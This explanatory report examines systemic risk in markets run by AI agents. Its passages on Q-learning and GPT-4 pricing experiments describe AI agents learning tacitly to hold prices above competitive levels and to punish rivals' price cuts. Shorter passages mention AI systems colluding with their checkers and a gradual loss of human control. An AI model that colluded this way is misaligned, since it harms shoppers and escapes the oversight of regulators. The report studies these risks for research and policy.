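# Systemic Risk in Economies of AI Agents: Collusion, Cascading Failures and Gradual Loss of Human Control

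## What is systemic risk in an economy of AI agents?

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system stops working because of how its parts interact. The term is most familiar from finance, where one bank's failure can bring down others that had seemed sound. It also applies to markets in which AI systems buy, sell, set prices and invest for people and firms. Such a market can fail even when every AI system in it does what its owner asked, so systemic risk differs from the more familiar risks that a single system breaks down or that someone misuses it.

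AI agents can cause harm across a market without any of them disobeying instructions, as a hypothetical online market for one model of television shows. Households use shopping agents told to get the best deal, two retailers use pricing agents told to earn as much profit as possible, and investors use trading agents that buy and sell the retailers' shares on news of their sales. Suppose every shopping agent orders the television from both retailers to lock in the price, then cancels one order the day before delivery. The pricing agents register twice the real demand and raise the price, the retailers stock up to match, and the trading agents buy the shares on record sales. When the cancellations arrive, the retailers are left with unsold televisions, and the shares fall as the trading agents all sell at once. Late buyers have paid a price that the duplicate orders pushed up. The next season,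 both retailers charge a cancellation fee, so the early buyers lose too.

An agent here is an AI system that takes actions such as buying, pricing or trading on someone's behalf with little supervision. The principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe how the two divide the work: the user sets the goal, and the AI system chooses the means, changes them as new information comes in, calls on other AI systems for help, and makes payments itself. The household in the example asked only for a good deal and may not know about the double orders.

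The double order is also an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the party that causes it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by 44 researchers, gives a more everyday example. An assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user decide later which booking to keep. People could always do this by telephone, but the effort put them off. Hammond and colleagues also mention "hyper-switching", in which assistants keep moving their users to whichever product or service is best at the moment. If the product is a savings account, a bank could lose a large part of its deposits very quickly. The risk becomes systemic only when many households switch together.

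### Why testing agents one at a time misses the fault

In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other, drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. Suppose one seller's program charges 1% less than the rival, and the other's charges 25% more, perhaps because that seller has better reviews. If the rival's price stays at $50, each program sets a sensible price, $49.50 or $62.50. But when the programs react to each other, every full round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24. Starting from $50, the price passes a million dollars after 47 rounds. The fault arises from the interaction between the programs, so an engineer could not find it by inspecting each one separately.

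Hammond and colleagues produced a similar effect with language models. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which cars move right to let an ambulance pass, and another copy on Indian rules, under which cars move left. When they put the two models on the same simulated road, the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials. Unspecialised models failed in 2 of 40. The result shows that two agents can each follow their own rules correctly and still fail as a pair. It doesn't show how often such clashes occur in practice, because the experiment was small, the models are now old, and the experimenters built the clash in on purpose.

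Developers build and test AI systems mostly in isolation, a practice Hammond and colleagues criticised in 2025. Reed and colleagues describe a related problem within a single product. When one firm trains the model, another adapts it and a third uses it, a risk that comes from the combination may appear only once the product is in use. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents in groups, but a group's behaviour depends on which agents are in it, and no developer knows in advance which agents its own will interact with.

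### Payoffs, equilibrium and price competition

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes it possible to say which outcomes are stable. A payoff is what a participant gets from an outcome, measured in whatever it pursues. Return to the two retailers, A and B, and suppose that each buys the television wholesale for $400. A hundred shopping agents each buy one set from the cheaper shop, and they split evenly if the prices are equal. If the shops can charge only $600 or $550, the weekly profits are these:

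| | B charges $600 | B charges $550 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $600** | A $10,000, B $10,000 | A $0, B $15,000 |
| **A charges $550** | A $15,000, B $0 | A $7,500, B $7,500 |

A earns more by charging $550 whatever B charges, and the same holds for B. So both charge $550, although both would earn more if both charged $600. Charging $550 each is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. If both charged $600, either shop could add $5,000 to its profit by cutting its price to $550, so that is not a Nash equilibrium.

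If the shops can charge any price, they keep undercutting each other. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after Joseph Bertrand, who described it in 1883. Whenever both prices are above $400, at least one shop gains by charging slightly less than the other. If one shop charges $400 and the other charges more, the cheaper shop gains by raising its price to just below its rival's. A shop that charges less than $400 loses money on every set and would do better to stop selling. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to charge $400 and make no profit. Real products differ in brand, delivery and service, so a small price cut does not win every customer, and the equilibrium price is somewhat above cost. In both cases, the competitive price is the price in the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and any higher price is supracompetitive, whatever its cause.

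All this assumes that the shops set their prices once. Real shops set them again and again, and each can respond to what the other did before. Suppose both charge $600 on the understanding that if either undercuts, the other will charge $400 in every week after that. A shop that undercuts by a dollar takes the whole market for one week and earns nearly $20,000, then nothing. A shop that holds its price earns $10,000 every week. Write δ for what a dollar of next week's profit is worth today, a number between 0 and 1. The steady income is then worth

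10,000 + 10,000δ + 10,000δ² + … = 10,000 / (1 − δ),

which is at least 20,000 whenever δ is one half or more. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the weekly δ is about 0.999, so holding the high price pays easily. The threat is believable too, because charging $400 is an equilibrium of each single week and neither shop could do better by backing out of it alone. More sellers make the arrangement harder to keep up: with ten of them, each has a tenth of the market to protect and nine tenths to gain, and δ has to reach 0.9. Faster reactions make it easier. If the rival's pricing agent answers a cut within minutes, the profit from cutting lasts only minutes.

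This result has two limits. First, if both shops know which week is the last, neither has a reason to keep its price high that week. The threat then no longer deters price cuts in the week before, and the same reasoning rules out the high price in every earlier week. Second, charging $400 every week is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. The theory therefore shows that high prices can last, but not that two programs would arrive at them. Experiments are needed to test whether pricing algorithms can learn to do so without any agreement.

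### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and whether the agents' goals coincide. A failure is miscoordination when cooperation is wanted and the agents share a goal. For example, a retailer's pricing agent might start a sale in the same week that its stock-keeping agent lets the warehouse run down. A failure is conflict when cooperation is wanted but the agents' goals only partly overlap. Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome that could be improved for some of the agents without making another worse off. The double orders are an example, since all the households would be better off if none of them ordered twice, yet each gains by doing it. A failure is collusion when agents cooperate although cooperation is unwanted. When agents' goals are completely opposed,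 no failure of cooperation is possible, because whatever one gains the other loses.

Whether cooperation is wanted depends on whose interests count. The two retailers in the table would both be better off cooperating to charge more than $550, but for shoppers that price is what a working market should produce. Hammond and colleagues take the shoppers' view and treat markets as the standard example of a setting where cooperation is undesirable. They use "collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, including between a system and another that is supposed to check it. When discussing prices, it is more useful to define collusion narrowly as keeping prices above the competitive level through the expectation that a price cut will be punished. Economists call this collusion tacit when the sellers have no agreement.

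Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which arise from incentives, so more capable agents may produce worse results. Having each agent serve its principal faithfully is not enough to prevent this, because if the principals' interests clash, their agents will pursue the same conflict faster.

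The same survey lists seven risk factors that can cause these failures: private information, network effects (a small change in who is connected to whom alters the whole group), selection pressures that favour undesirable behaviour, feedback loops and other destabilising dynamics, difficulties with commitment and trust, goals or abilities that emerge only in a group, and security holes that exist only where agents interact. Some failures come from plain incompetence rather than the clever pursuit of goals, as with the textbook. Most of these dynamics had yet to appear in February 2025, according to *New Report*, a short summary by the survey's publisher, the Cooperative AI Foundation.

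### What agents may buy and trade at the end of 2026

Since then companies have given agents access to money, usually within limits that the principal sets. Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, reached subscribers to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan worldwide on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises that a dot can notice that a television the user bought has become $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once the user approves. American Plus subscribers also got Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). More than 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT, according to a Korean news report (송, 2026, *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*). That is roughly the most who could use such an agent through OpenAI, and far more than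 the number who let one spend money.

Actual spending by agents is still tiny. Agents placed $20 million of orders through the payment company Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026, according to New York Times reporting cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier, so the agents' share was about one dollar in two thousand. The e-commerce company Shopify said that agents were selling 3.3 times as much as on the previous Black Friday. That multiple gives little idea of the size of the sales because, as *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026) pointed out, nobody had put a dollar figure on them.

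Low trust and unreliable performance both discourage shoppers from using AI agents. According to figures collected in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026), 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle a transaction. When Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the shopping trips ended with a suitable purchase or suggestion. Some sellers also block agents, as Amazon does with those of other companies, according to *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (PYMNTS, 2026).

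Trading has gone further. In May 2026 the American brokerage Robinhood began to let customers connect their own agents, and by late September more than 150,000 of them had opened accounts for the purpose, Robinhood (2026) announced. It then presented a simpler version inside its app. The agent can reach only the money in a separate account, and the customer has to approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. Robinhood reported that agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day, or roughly 200 times per account. The tools include sources of market data, so the number of trades is probably much smaller, although Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, wrote that agents were already "transacting" that often. Roberts put the potential users at about 29 million and raised the possibility that agents might all move into or out of an investment together.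 The demonstration he described offered a choice of three models from two companies, so many of these agents will share the same underlying model. Rival firms including eToro and Coinbase also let customers connect agents.

Sellers began automating before buyers did. German petrol stations widely adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017, and most such programs are far simpler than a language model. The small share of shopping that agents do therefore limits the risk of some failures but not others. Agents would have to control a large part of a bank's deposits before moving that money could endanger the bank, whereas two sellers with pricing software are enough to keep a local price high.

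### Months, minutes and decades

The failures also develop at very different speeds. Sellers can hold prices above the competitive level for months or years, with the harm adding up by a few dollars per purchase. A competition authority has time to collect data and act, if it can distinguish these prices from ones raised by higher costs. A crash, in which one agent's selling lowers prices and sets off selling by others, can be over within minutes. That is too fast for officials to step in, so protections such as circuit breakers have to be in place beforehand. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts or slows trading once prices pass a set limit.

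Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. It would take decades, and every decision behind it could look reasonable at the time, such as handing one more task to an agent that does it more cheaply. Researchers can study records of prices and crashes, but because disempowerment would be so slow, the decisive evidence would come late, perhaps after the people who needed it had lost the means to act on it. Much of the case for and against this risk therefore has to rest on argument.

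## How can pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high without an agreement?

Like the two television shops, sellers can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects its rivals to punish a price cut and cares enough about later profit. If the punishment lasts for ever, two sellers can keep prices high only if δ, the weight each gives the next round's profit compared with this round's, is at least 1/2. With n sellers, the minimum is 1 − 1/n, which is 2/3 for three sellers and 3/4 for four.

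The punishment need not last forever. Suppose two sellers share a monopoly profit of 100 each round, so that each earns 50, and a seller that undercuts slightly takes the whole 100. The rival then prices at cost for a few rounds, after which both return to the high price. The seller that undercuts gains an extra 50 immediately but loses 50 in every round of punishment. At δ = 0.95, one round of punishment costs it 47.5 in today's terms, slightly too little to deter undercutting, but two rounds cost it 92.6. Short punishments suit learning programs because these programs sometimes try a price at random. If punishment never ended, the first accidental cut would leave both sellers stuck at the low price.

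### How Q-learning works

Most experiments on algorithmic collusion use Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to repeat actions that have earned high rewards and drop those that have not. The program starts with no information about costs, customers or rivals, only a table. Each row stands for a situation, such as the prices that both sellers charged last round, and each column for a price the program could charge now. Each entry is an estimate of the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation, with later profit discounted by a factor δ.

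At the start of a round the program goes to the row for last round's prices. Usually it charges the price with the highest entry in that row. With probability ε it picks a price at random instead, because it can learn what a price earns only by charging it. It then collects its profit π, moves to the row for the new pair of prices, and corrects the one entry it has just used:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (π + δ × highest entry in the new row).

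The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets. In the market above, with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, holding the high price forever is worth 50/0.05 = 1,000. Suppose the entry for undercutting also stands at 1,000, and the rival answers any cut with two rounds of pricing at cost. The program undercuts and earns 100. The best entry in the new row is 902.5, the value today of two rounds without profit and then 50 a round. The entry for undercutting becomes 0.85 × 1,000 + 0.15 × (100 + 0.95 × 902.5), or about 994. Further tries bring it down towards 957, and the program stops undercutting. The lower entry reflects the profit lost to the rival's punishment, even though nothing in the table represents a rival or a threat.

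In this example, the rival already punishes. It is harder to predict whether two programs that both learn from scratch will end up punishing each other. No general theorem settles this, because each program learns in a market that the other keeps changing.

### Two programs in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, therefore ran the contest on a computer. Two firms sell competing products that each cost 1 to make. Demand follows the logit formula, in which the share of customers who choose product i is

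qᵢ = e^((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) / (Σⱼ e^((aⱼ − pⱼ)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)).

Here a is a product's quality, p its price, a₀ the appeal of buying neither product, and μ a measure of how different the products are. Lowering a product's price wins it more customers but never all of them. The competitive price in this market is about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.9. Each program could choose among 15 prices and stored only the previous round's prices, so its table had 225 rows and 3,375 entries. Random choices became less frequent only slowly. In the main experiment, a program still chose at random in two rounds out of three after 100,000 rounds, and in about one out of 55 after a million. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, continuing each session until neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds.

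They measured the outcome by the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Across a grid of 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates, Δ lay between 70% and 90%. In the main experiment it was 85%.

High prices alone do not prove collusion in the narrow sense, so Calvano and colleagues tested whether the programs punished price cuts. Once prices had settled, they forced one program to cut its price for a single round and left the other free to respond. Where both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. In most cases prices returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. More than 95% of the forced cuts lost money for the program that made them, typically 3 to 4% of its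 discounted profit. After a small forced cut, both programs' prices fell even further before recovering, which would not happen if they were merely drifting back to their resting point.

The programs also priced almost competitively when collusion could not work. Without memory, they could not punish a rival's price cut, and the profit gain was small. The patience threshold in this market is about 0.4 rather than 1/2, because a price cut wins only some of the rival's customers. With δ at 0.35, below that threshold, the profit gain fell to 16%, and the coarse list of prices could account for 12 of those 16 percentage points.

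More sellers weakened collusion without ending it. The profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Part of that drop came from the larger tables the programs had to learn, which exceeded 750,000 entries with four firms. More exploration brought the three-firm figure back up to nearly 75%. In early laboratory experiments, people often colluded in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in fours, though some later groups of three or four people did about as well as the programs. A competitor that entered and left the market at random weakened collusion more, pushing the gain below 60% and making many price cuts profitable.

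At the middle of the grid, the programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to learn, which is about eight years if each round lasts five minutes. Profits began to rise well before that, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But most of what a program learned was how to coordinate with one particular rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

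*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also found Q-learners that punish price cuts, in a market simple enough that their strategies could be interpreted. The most successful ones had learned "win-stay, lose-shift", which means repeating a move that went well and changing one that went badly. Results varied widely in markets that mixed algorithms with people, because the people played in many different ways.

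### Collusion by mistake

A price can also stay high because a program has never learned that cutting it would raise profits. Abada and Lambin (2020) raised this possibility after seeing programs that traded stored electricity make seemingly collusive decisions. In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) then showed that Q-learners that had seemed collusive played more competitively once they explored more thoroughly. Some more sophisticated algorithms also exploited the seemingly collusive ones. If high prices usually result from this failure to learn, better software will bring them down.

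Others had found high prices even among programs with no memory, which cannot punish price cuts. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, replied that such cases are spurious and result from how the programs explore. These programs start with very high profit estimates for every price. They try a new price only because every price tried so far has earned less than estimated, and they stop exploring once the estimates match actual profits. In a market with a cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2, memoryless programs that explored this way settled well above cost. Memoryless programs that explored at random almost always ended at 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With memory and a high δ, random explorers earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit and punished price cuts.

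This is a good answer for the 2020 experiment, because the same exploration rule produces high prices where punishment can work and competitive prices where it cannot. Calvano and colleagues also calculated how much profit a program lost by not responding perfectly to its trained rival. The loss never averaged more than 1.2%, which leaves little for a cleverer opponent to exploit. The programs that Abada and colleagues saw exploited may have learned less. Even so, the result depends on how much the programs explore. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learners with enough random exploration did not collude, and adds that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used in pricing.

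The objection that the algorithms learn slowly is harder to answer. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) critique the method in detail in *Artificial Collusion*. The published version concludes that Q-learning reaches collusion only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's aims. Both firms must also commit to the same algorithm, start it at the same moment, and give it the same settings and list of prices, even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried performed better. They argue that so much matching suggests the firms would need an explicit agreement.

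Pricing algorithms can learn to collude even when firms are not identical. Calvano and colleagues gave one firm a quarter of the other's costs and still found a profit gain of 71%. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2023) let each firm choose its own exploration rate and showed that every equilibrium is collusive, with firms tending to explore more than is good for their joint profit. But Conjeaud's firms care only about their average profit in the very long run, so a million rounds of random prices cost them nothing, whereas a real shop loses money on every bad price it tries. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) describes exploration under this kind of scoring as a "costless pre-game".

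The critics therefore have the better case about plain Q-learning in live markets. Calvano and colleagues showed that trial and error can produce real collusion, but a firm would have little reason to wait while the algorithm learns. Faster methods weaken this objection. In their reply, Calvano and colleagues point to Frick, whose programs learned to collude much faster than Q-learners, also without supervision. Language-model agents are already trained when firms deploy them, so they don't start from scratch.

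### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proved that high prices can arise without threats and without a failure to find the best price. Both sides of the dispute so far assume that one of these is the cause.

In the model, seller A uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much as A would have earned by charging any single fixed price throughout. Seller B draws its price at random from fixed odds and never reacts to A, so it cannot threaten A.

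For example, suppose two sellers, A and B, have no costs, and each round a shopper who will pay up to $100 buys from the cheaper one. B charges $100 in 37% of rounds. In the rest, it draws a price between $37 and $100, with the odds set so that, overall, B's price is higher than any price p in that range with probability 37/p. If A charges $50, it makes a sale with probability 37/50 and earns $37 on average. If it charges $99, it sells with probability 37/99 and earns the same average. A therefore gains nothing by undercutting, and B can make prices near $100 the best choice for A by changing the odds slightly. Once A's algorithm has settled there, B makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price, and it also earns about $37 on average. The shopper pays about $74 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to zero.

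Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that something like this happens with any no-regret algorithm. B doesn't need the ideal odds either, only a policy that earns as much as a suitable random one would. The fractions of the monopoly price they could prove are small, but their numerical work suggests the true figure is at least 74%. If A uses a stricter "no-swap-regret" algorithm, which also guarantees that A could not have gained by replacing every use of one price with another, the result is also stable, because for some fixed odds the two sellers' choices of algorithm form a Nash equilibrium.

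This makes a ban hard to write. A rule against algorithms that encode threats would cover neither seller. A rule against no-regret algorithms would be counterproductive, because prices fall to the competitive level when both sellers use common types of them. The remaining option is to ban B's fixed odds, but they look like an ordinary, rather lazy way to set prices. "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," Roth told Quanta Magazine in *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, adding that this has not historically been illegal. The high price results from the two algorithms interacting, so a regulator who inspects either one alone will find nothing wrong.

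Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, would permit only no-swap-regret algorithms, and has devised with two students a way to test for this property without reading the code. Hartline denies that Roth's example is collusion, because collusion requires two parties who can each refuse. Under the narrow definition, which requires punishment, Hartline is right, but the shopper still pays $74. Taken literally, Hartline's proposal would also outlaw a shop that simply never reconsidered its prices.

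### Algorithms that ignore their rivals

Many pricing programs ignore rivals for convenience, rather than on purpose as B did, and estimate demand from their own prices and sales alone. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies what happens when sellers do this. In one of its examples, two sellers with no costs each sell 2.5 − p + 0.4r units, where p is the seller's own price and r is its rival's. The competitive price is 1.56, and the price that maximises joint profit is 2.08.

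Suppose the two sellers' prices happen to rise and fall together. A seller that raises its price by 1 loses one unit of sales but regains 0.4 of a unit because its rival's price rises by the same amount. A program that uses only its own records will estimate the loss at 0.6 and treat customers as less sensitive to price than they are. It will then choose the price p that maximises p × (2.5 − 0.6p), which is 2.08, the same price a cartel would choose. If the sellers vary their prices independently, each estimates the loss correctly and prices settle at 1.56.

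*Algorithmic Collusion*, by Hansen, Misra and Pai, had already found that prices depend on the quality of the sellers' price experiments. Prices ended at the competitive level when random swings in demand obscured the experiments' results. When the results were clear, identical programs ran their experiments in step and prices ended above that level. Wu and Zeevi added noisy demand and independent random variation in each seller's prices. With a rate of experimentation close to ideal for a monopolist, they simulated the same market three times, and one run ended near the competitive price, one near the cartel price and one in between.

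They also found that these high prices are fragile. A seller that experiments more than its rivals learns more and earns more, so all of them are pushed towards constant experimentation, which brings prices down to the competitive level. A seller that includes rivals' prices in its estimates does better still. When sellers can choose whether to include them, the only equilibrium is for all of them to do so, and prices are competitive. This finding is reassuring about sellers that can observe their rivals and will change software for a better return. It doesn't apply to punishment, because Wu and Zeevi's sellers maximise only the current round's revenue. Baek and colleagues, whose work Wu and Zeevi cite, showed in 2026 that sellers that experiment for a while and then stop can still end up with high prices.

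### Trading algorithms

In financial markets, traders can raise their joint profit by trading less. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated two speculators that know an asset's true value and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. Their orders move the price towards that value, so larger orders reduce their profit per unit. If the price moves in proportion to total orders, each speculator acting alone trades a third of the amount that would bring the price to the true value. In a cartel, each would trade a quarter of that amount and earn about an eighth more.

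The market also contains a market maker who sets the price, "noise traders" who buy and sell at random, and investors who respond to the price but not to news. When there are many such investors and little noise trading, the programs can tell from last round's price whether anyone traded heavily. They learned to trade cautiously and to respond to a large price movement by both trading heavily for about two rounds, which hurt them both. Their profit gain was about 0.75, and profits were roughly 10% above the competitive level. When Dou and colleagues removed last round's price from the programs' tables, the gain dropped to zero, which is strong evidence that punishment was keeping profits high.

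When noise trading is heavy, the price can't reveal a rival's large order. Profits stayed high anyway, because the programs' learning was biased against large orders. A large order sometimes loses a lot of money because noise traders happen to trade in the same direction. The program then gives large orders a very low value and stops making them, so it never corrects the estimate. When a large order happens to do well, the program overvalues it, but then repeats it and soon corrects the error. Both programs therefore drift towards small orders, and each profits because the other trades less. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more heavily for a round, it gained, the other lost, and no punishment followed.

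This is collusion by mistake in another market, and it complicates any remedy because extra noise weakens punishment but strengthens the learning bias. As noise increases, excess profits first fall and then rise again. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to calling any of this collusion when the economists themselves rule out agreement, communication and intent. The objection holds for the learning bias even under the economists' usual definition, which requires punishment but not agreement. The punishing programs meet that definition, so for them the objection is only about which word to use.

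Because the speculators hold back in both cases, prices reflect less of what they know, stray further from true values and move more in response to an order. A pension fund that relies on market prices would have worse information, even if it never traded with the speculators.

The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle, which at one round per second is about eight months to nearly 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues answer that hedge funds already train trading programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones. It is doubtful that restraint learned in simulation survives in a real market, at least when it depends on punishment. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes experiments in which collusion between pricing programs broke down once they moved from their training environment to the market.

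## Do language-model agents collude when they set prices?

Q-learning programs probably learn too slowly to collude in a real shop, but language-model agents can set a plausible price in the first round. These agents make decisions using a large language model that follows written instructions. In most simulated markets they keep prices above the competitive level, and they often reach those prices within a few dozen rounds. But they punish price cuts less reliably than Q-learning programs do, so a seller that undercuts them often does well.

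### Two prompts in one market

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learners. The competitive price in this market is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Each run lasted 300 rounds. Before setting each price, an agent received its production cost, a price it should not exceed, both sellers' prices over the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous round. It was not told how customers respond to prices or that its rival was also a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

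The instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion or retaliation. Fish and colleagues tested two versions that differ in only a few lines. The first, called the profit prompt here, adds that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, the sales prompt, encourages riskier experiments and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

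They ran each version 21 times and averaged the last 50 rounds. With the sales prompt, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the two sellers together earned close to what a monopolist would. The extra fact in the sales prompt does not explain the difference, because agents with the profit prompt also answered, when asked, that a lower price usually sells more.

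A shopkeeper could write the profit prompt without intending to collude. Asking the model about the risk would not help either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, its answer was no.

In February 2026 they repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length before answering. (The version of the paper that reports this is dated March 2025, evidently a mistake for 2026.) The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, so after two years of progress in the models, the typical run still ended more than halfway to the monopoly price.

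### Fear of a price war

The agents' notes suggest that they expect to be punished for cutting prices, an expectation that collusion in the narrow sense requires. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one, and most of those came from agents with the profit prompt. But the 239 sentences were only about 0.3% of the 88,419 in the agents' plans, and the reasons a model states may not be the ones that determine its price.

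Fish and colleagues therefore tested whether the notes affected the price. They reset finished runs to an early round, replaced the agent's notes with one sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both tests also erased the agent's other notes, so the opposite results show that the content of the sentence affected the price.

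The effect is real but amounts to less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. It was larger with the sales prompt (0.058) than with the profit prompt (0.020), perhaps because the profit prompt already inclines agents to avoid price wars. An agent that reads such a note every round might raise its price further over time.

The agents punished price cuts only mildly. With the profit prompt, when one seller cut its price by ten cents, the other cut its own by about one cent in the next round and by less in later rounds, which is far too little to make the original cut unprofitable. The response was even smaller with the sales prompt. These estimates average over ordinary price movements, so a sudden large cut might provoke a stronger reaction. But when Fish and colleagues gave one seller the profit prompt and the other the sales prompt, the seller with the sales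 prompt charged less and earned more. The agents seem to keep prices high because they expect a cut to start a price war, although their rivals mostly would not respond that way.

Theory also predicts that impatient sellers find it harder to collude. When Fish and colleagues added a statement to the sales prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. This is a weak test, though, because the added statement does not specify how much to prefer earlier profit.

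### Unequal sellers and more of them

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, told agents how patient to be by stating a discount factor δ in their prompts. A patient agent had a δ of 0.95, and one that should ignore the future had a δ of 0. The agents ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in the same market as before. Each result is an average of ten runs.

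| Sellers | Average price | Rise above 1.47 | What punishment theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, both impatient | 1.47 | 0% | Competitive price: no threat works |
| Two, both patient | 1.80 | 22% | High price possible |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | No threat deters the impatient seller |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | The other seller can undercut with less risk |
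| Three, all patient | 2.00 | 36% | Harder to sustain than with two |
| Four, all patient | 1.63 | 11% | Harder still |
| Five, all patient | 1.51 | 3% | Hardest |
| Large and small model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% | Little change: both can still punish |

Prices do not fall all the way when one seller is impatient, even though that seller has no reason to respond to a threat of punishment. The remaining 10% could arise without punishment. If a patient seller knows that its rival always picks the best price for the current round, it can raise its own price to get the rival to raise its price too. In this market, the patient seller's most profitable price is then about 1.65, and the rival's best response is about 1.55. In one typical run, the agents settled at 1.65 and 1.60.

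Unequal data weakens punishment directly. Let G be the extra profit from undercutting for one round, L the profit lost in each round of permanent punishment, and ρ the probability that the rival notices the cut. A seller then holds the high price only if

δ ≥ G / (G + ρL).

If G and L are equal, the minimum δ is 0.5 when the rival always notices and 0.8 when it notices one cut in four. A seller that cannot see its rival's prices can still notice its own sales falling, so ρ is not zero. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the better-informed agent first tried 1.65, got no response, and eventually settled at 1.55, five cents below its rival.

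The effect of the number of sellers is less straightforward. At δ = 0.95, threats could hold prices up even among five sellers, since the minimum δ for five sellers of identical products is only 0.8. The difficulty seems to be settling on a common price. Two sellers took 195 rounds on average, three took 208, four took 542, and five never did within the 1,000 rounds allowed. Contrary to the usual expectation, three sellers did better than two, and they settled at exactly the price a monopolist would charge for three products. That price is 2.00, and a round number may be easy to agree on without talking.

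The table also understates the rises in larger markets, because Keppo and colleagues compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls to about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Relative to those prices, the rises are 46%, 23% and 15%. Collusion was much weaker with five sellers, but even the cheapest of them charged well above the competitive price.

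A difference in model size hardly mattered. The larger model held a steady price at first, and the smaller one (14 billion parameters) gradually matched it. The larger model then cut its price slightly below the smaller model's to take more of the sales.

Collusion looked less fragile with GPT-5-mini, a newer model. Two patient agents charged 57% above the competitive price. Prices were still 36% above it when the agents had unequal patience and 42% above it when they had unequal data. Two impatient agents charged 1.05, well below the price that would have maximized their immediate profit. GPT-5-mini overshot in both directions, as if it were imitating patience or impatience rather than calculating the best price.

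### What the agent sees

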